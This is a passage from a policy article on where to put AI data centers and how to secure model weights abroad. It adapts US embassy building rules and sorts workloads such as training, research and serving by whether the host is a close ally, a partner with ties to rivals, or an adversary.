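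Congress has since decided that the embassy rule was too rigid. A 2022 law meant to control what its supporters called "skyrocketing costs" encouraged the State Department to use waivers and let it protect buildings by other means, according to the Congressional Research Service. A data center owner could be similarly flexible. On a cramped urban site, a strong wall and a road closed to trucks may help more than trying to find another 50 feet of land.

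The 1999 law also required American officials in a city to work on the same site, which makes them easier to guard. Copying that rule for data centers would be a mistake in a region under drone attack. Spreading data centers out, as the UAE now plans to do, keeps one attack from disabling them all, but each additional site needs its own guards, inspectors and secure storage. An owner could get most of the benefit of both approaches by spreading ordinary computing widely and keeping the weights of its best models at one or two well-protected sites, with spare capacity in another country.

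### The arguments over building abroad

Pilz and RAND's Yusuf Mahmood think model weights are much harder to secure abroad, but they were discussing sites that would train new models. Their argument is strongest for those sites, which hold a company's methods and unfinished models as well as its weights. It is weaker for data centers that only run finished models for customers, though a thief could still take the weights from them. Pilz also worried that the United States would lose influence over how people use the chips, which could happen without any theft.

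Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue for building in allied countries. They say the United States can't supply all the computing power AI will need, because its grids are short of capacity and voters increasingly oppose new sites. Canada has hydroelectric power, northern Europe has a cool climate, and Australia has sun. A network spread across several countries would also survive the loss of any one site. Allies that host data centers would have more reason to stay within an American-led group rather than make their own arrangements with China.

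They are much more cautious about the Gulf. They accept that the United States should work with Gulf states, but point to those states' close ties with the Chinese government, their interest in surveillance and the danger of war. They also doubt that the region has enough electricity. The Gulf countries generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023. The five-gigawatt project planned for the UAE would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year at full power, more than 5 percent of that total.

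War on the Rocks argues that a government whose AI runs on American chips and software comes to depend on the United States, which can then insist on audits and keep Chinese suppliers out. The UAE has already agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for chips. Transformer warns that blocking exports might push Arab governments closer to China.

This argument is persuasive about chips and ordinary cloud services, but it doesn't show that the weights of the best models need to be sent abroad too. The UAE could depend on American technology just as much if its campus ran older models. The United States would also come to depend on the host, which would give the host leverage, and Brookings warns that the United States might have to promise to defend the sites.

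Brookings's conditional approach is to decide case by case what can go where, and it fits most of these points. Brookings divides the risks of building abroad into theft and tampering, the host's legal powers, long-term dependency, and physical attack. Embassy building practices mainly address theft and tampering. For the other risks, an owner needs legal agreements to address the host's powers, spare capacity elsewhere to limit dependency, and a safer location or air defenses to protect against attack. Brookings also expects the risks to vary with who operates the site. For example, an American cloud company that runs its own site can dismiss a guard it distrusts, but a tenant in a data hall that G42 runs may have to ask G42 to do so.

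The approach's weakness is that it is unfinished. Over the nine months from August 2026, Brookings plans to publish its method for comparing workloads and countries, but builders in Abu Dhabi are already pouring concrete.

### Sorting workloads and hosts

In the meantime, an owner can decide roughly based on the kind of work the site will do and the kind of country it is in. In the table, close allies are countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom, partners with ties to rivals are the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and adversaries are China and Russia. The entries are judgments, not established rules.

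| | Close ally | Partner with ties to rivals | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the most advanced models | Embassy rules for the whole training hall | Keep at home or in an allied country | Never |
| Running unreleased models for research | Embassy rules for a secure hall | Keep at home or in an allied country | Never |
| Serving customers with the best models | Encrypted inference, with embassy rules for key and control rooms | A secure hall with encrypted inference, or an older model | Never |
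| Running older or open models | Ordinary construction | Ordinary construction, with checks on who uses the chips | Serve from another country, where the law allows |

Training has the least need to be abroad, since no user is waiting for an immediate answer. It is also hard to confine to a small secure zone, because thousands of chips work on the same weights at once. If a company trains in an allied country because it can't get power at home, it should plan for strict rules throughout the training hall and estimate their cost before choosing the site.

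Research on unreleased models deserves nearly the same care. Researchers run these models constantly to test ideas, and a thief who watched their work might learn how the company plans to build the next one. Brookings counts both this research and training as part of developing frontier models. The staff who do the research are mostly in the company's own offices, so moving it to Abu Dhabi would give the company chips and power but no customers.

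Serving customers is the hardest case because companies have real reasons to do it locally. Speed is usually a weak one. A signal takes roughly 60 milliseconds to travel 12,000 kilometers through fiber, which is barely noticeable when a model needs several seconds to write an answer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that these delays don't matter much for most uses of AI today, though they may for robots, self-driving cars and live translation. Laws that require data to stay in the country are often a better reason to build locally. A company could still satisfy some of these laws by storing customers' files and running an older model in the country.

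In a close ally, the local security service could vet electricians and guards, which would ease the shortage of cleared Americans. The owner should still protect the keys and control rooms, because Chinese and Russian spies work in allied countries too, and friendly governments have their own intelligence services. In a partner country such as the UAE, the owner can't count on local vetting, so the secure hall has to provide more of the protection.

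These categories will need regular review because both models and host countries change. Today's best model may be surpassed within a year or two, and the owner can then move it out of the secure hall to make room for its successor. If a partner country moved closer to China, the owner could withdraw its best weights and keep the ordinary halls running, but it could not turn an ordinary hall into a secure one as quickly if relations improved. An owner unsure about a host should therefore reserve a plot for a secure hall, with its own gate and cable route, and leave it empty until the company has decided which models to run there.
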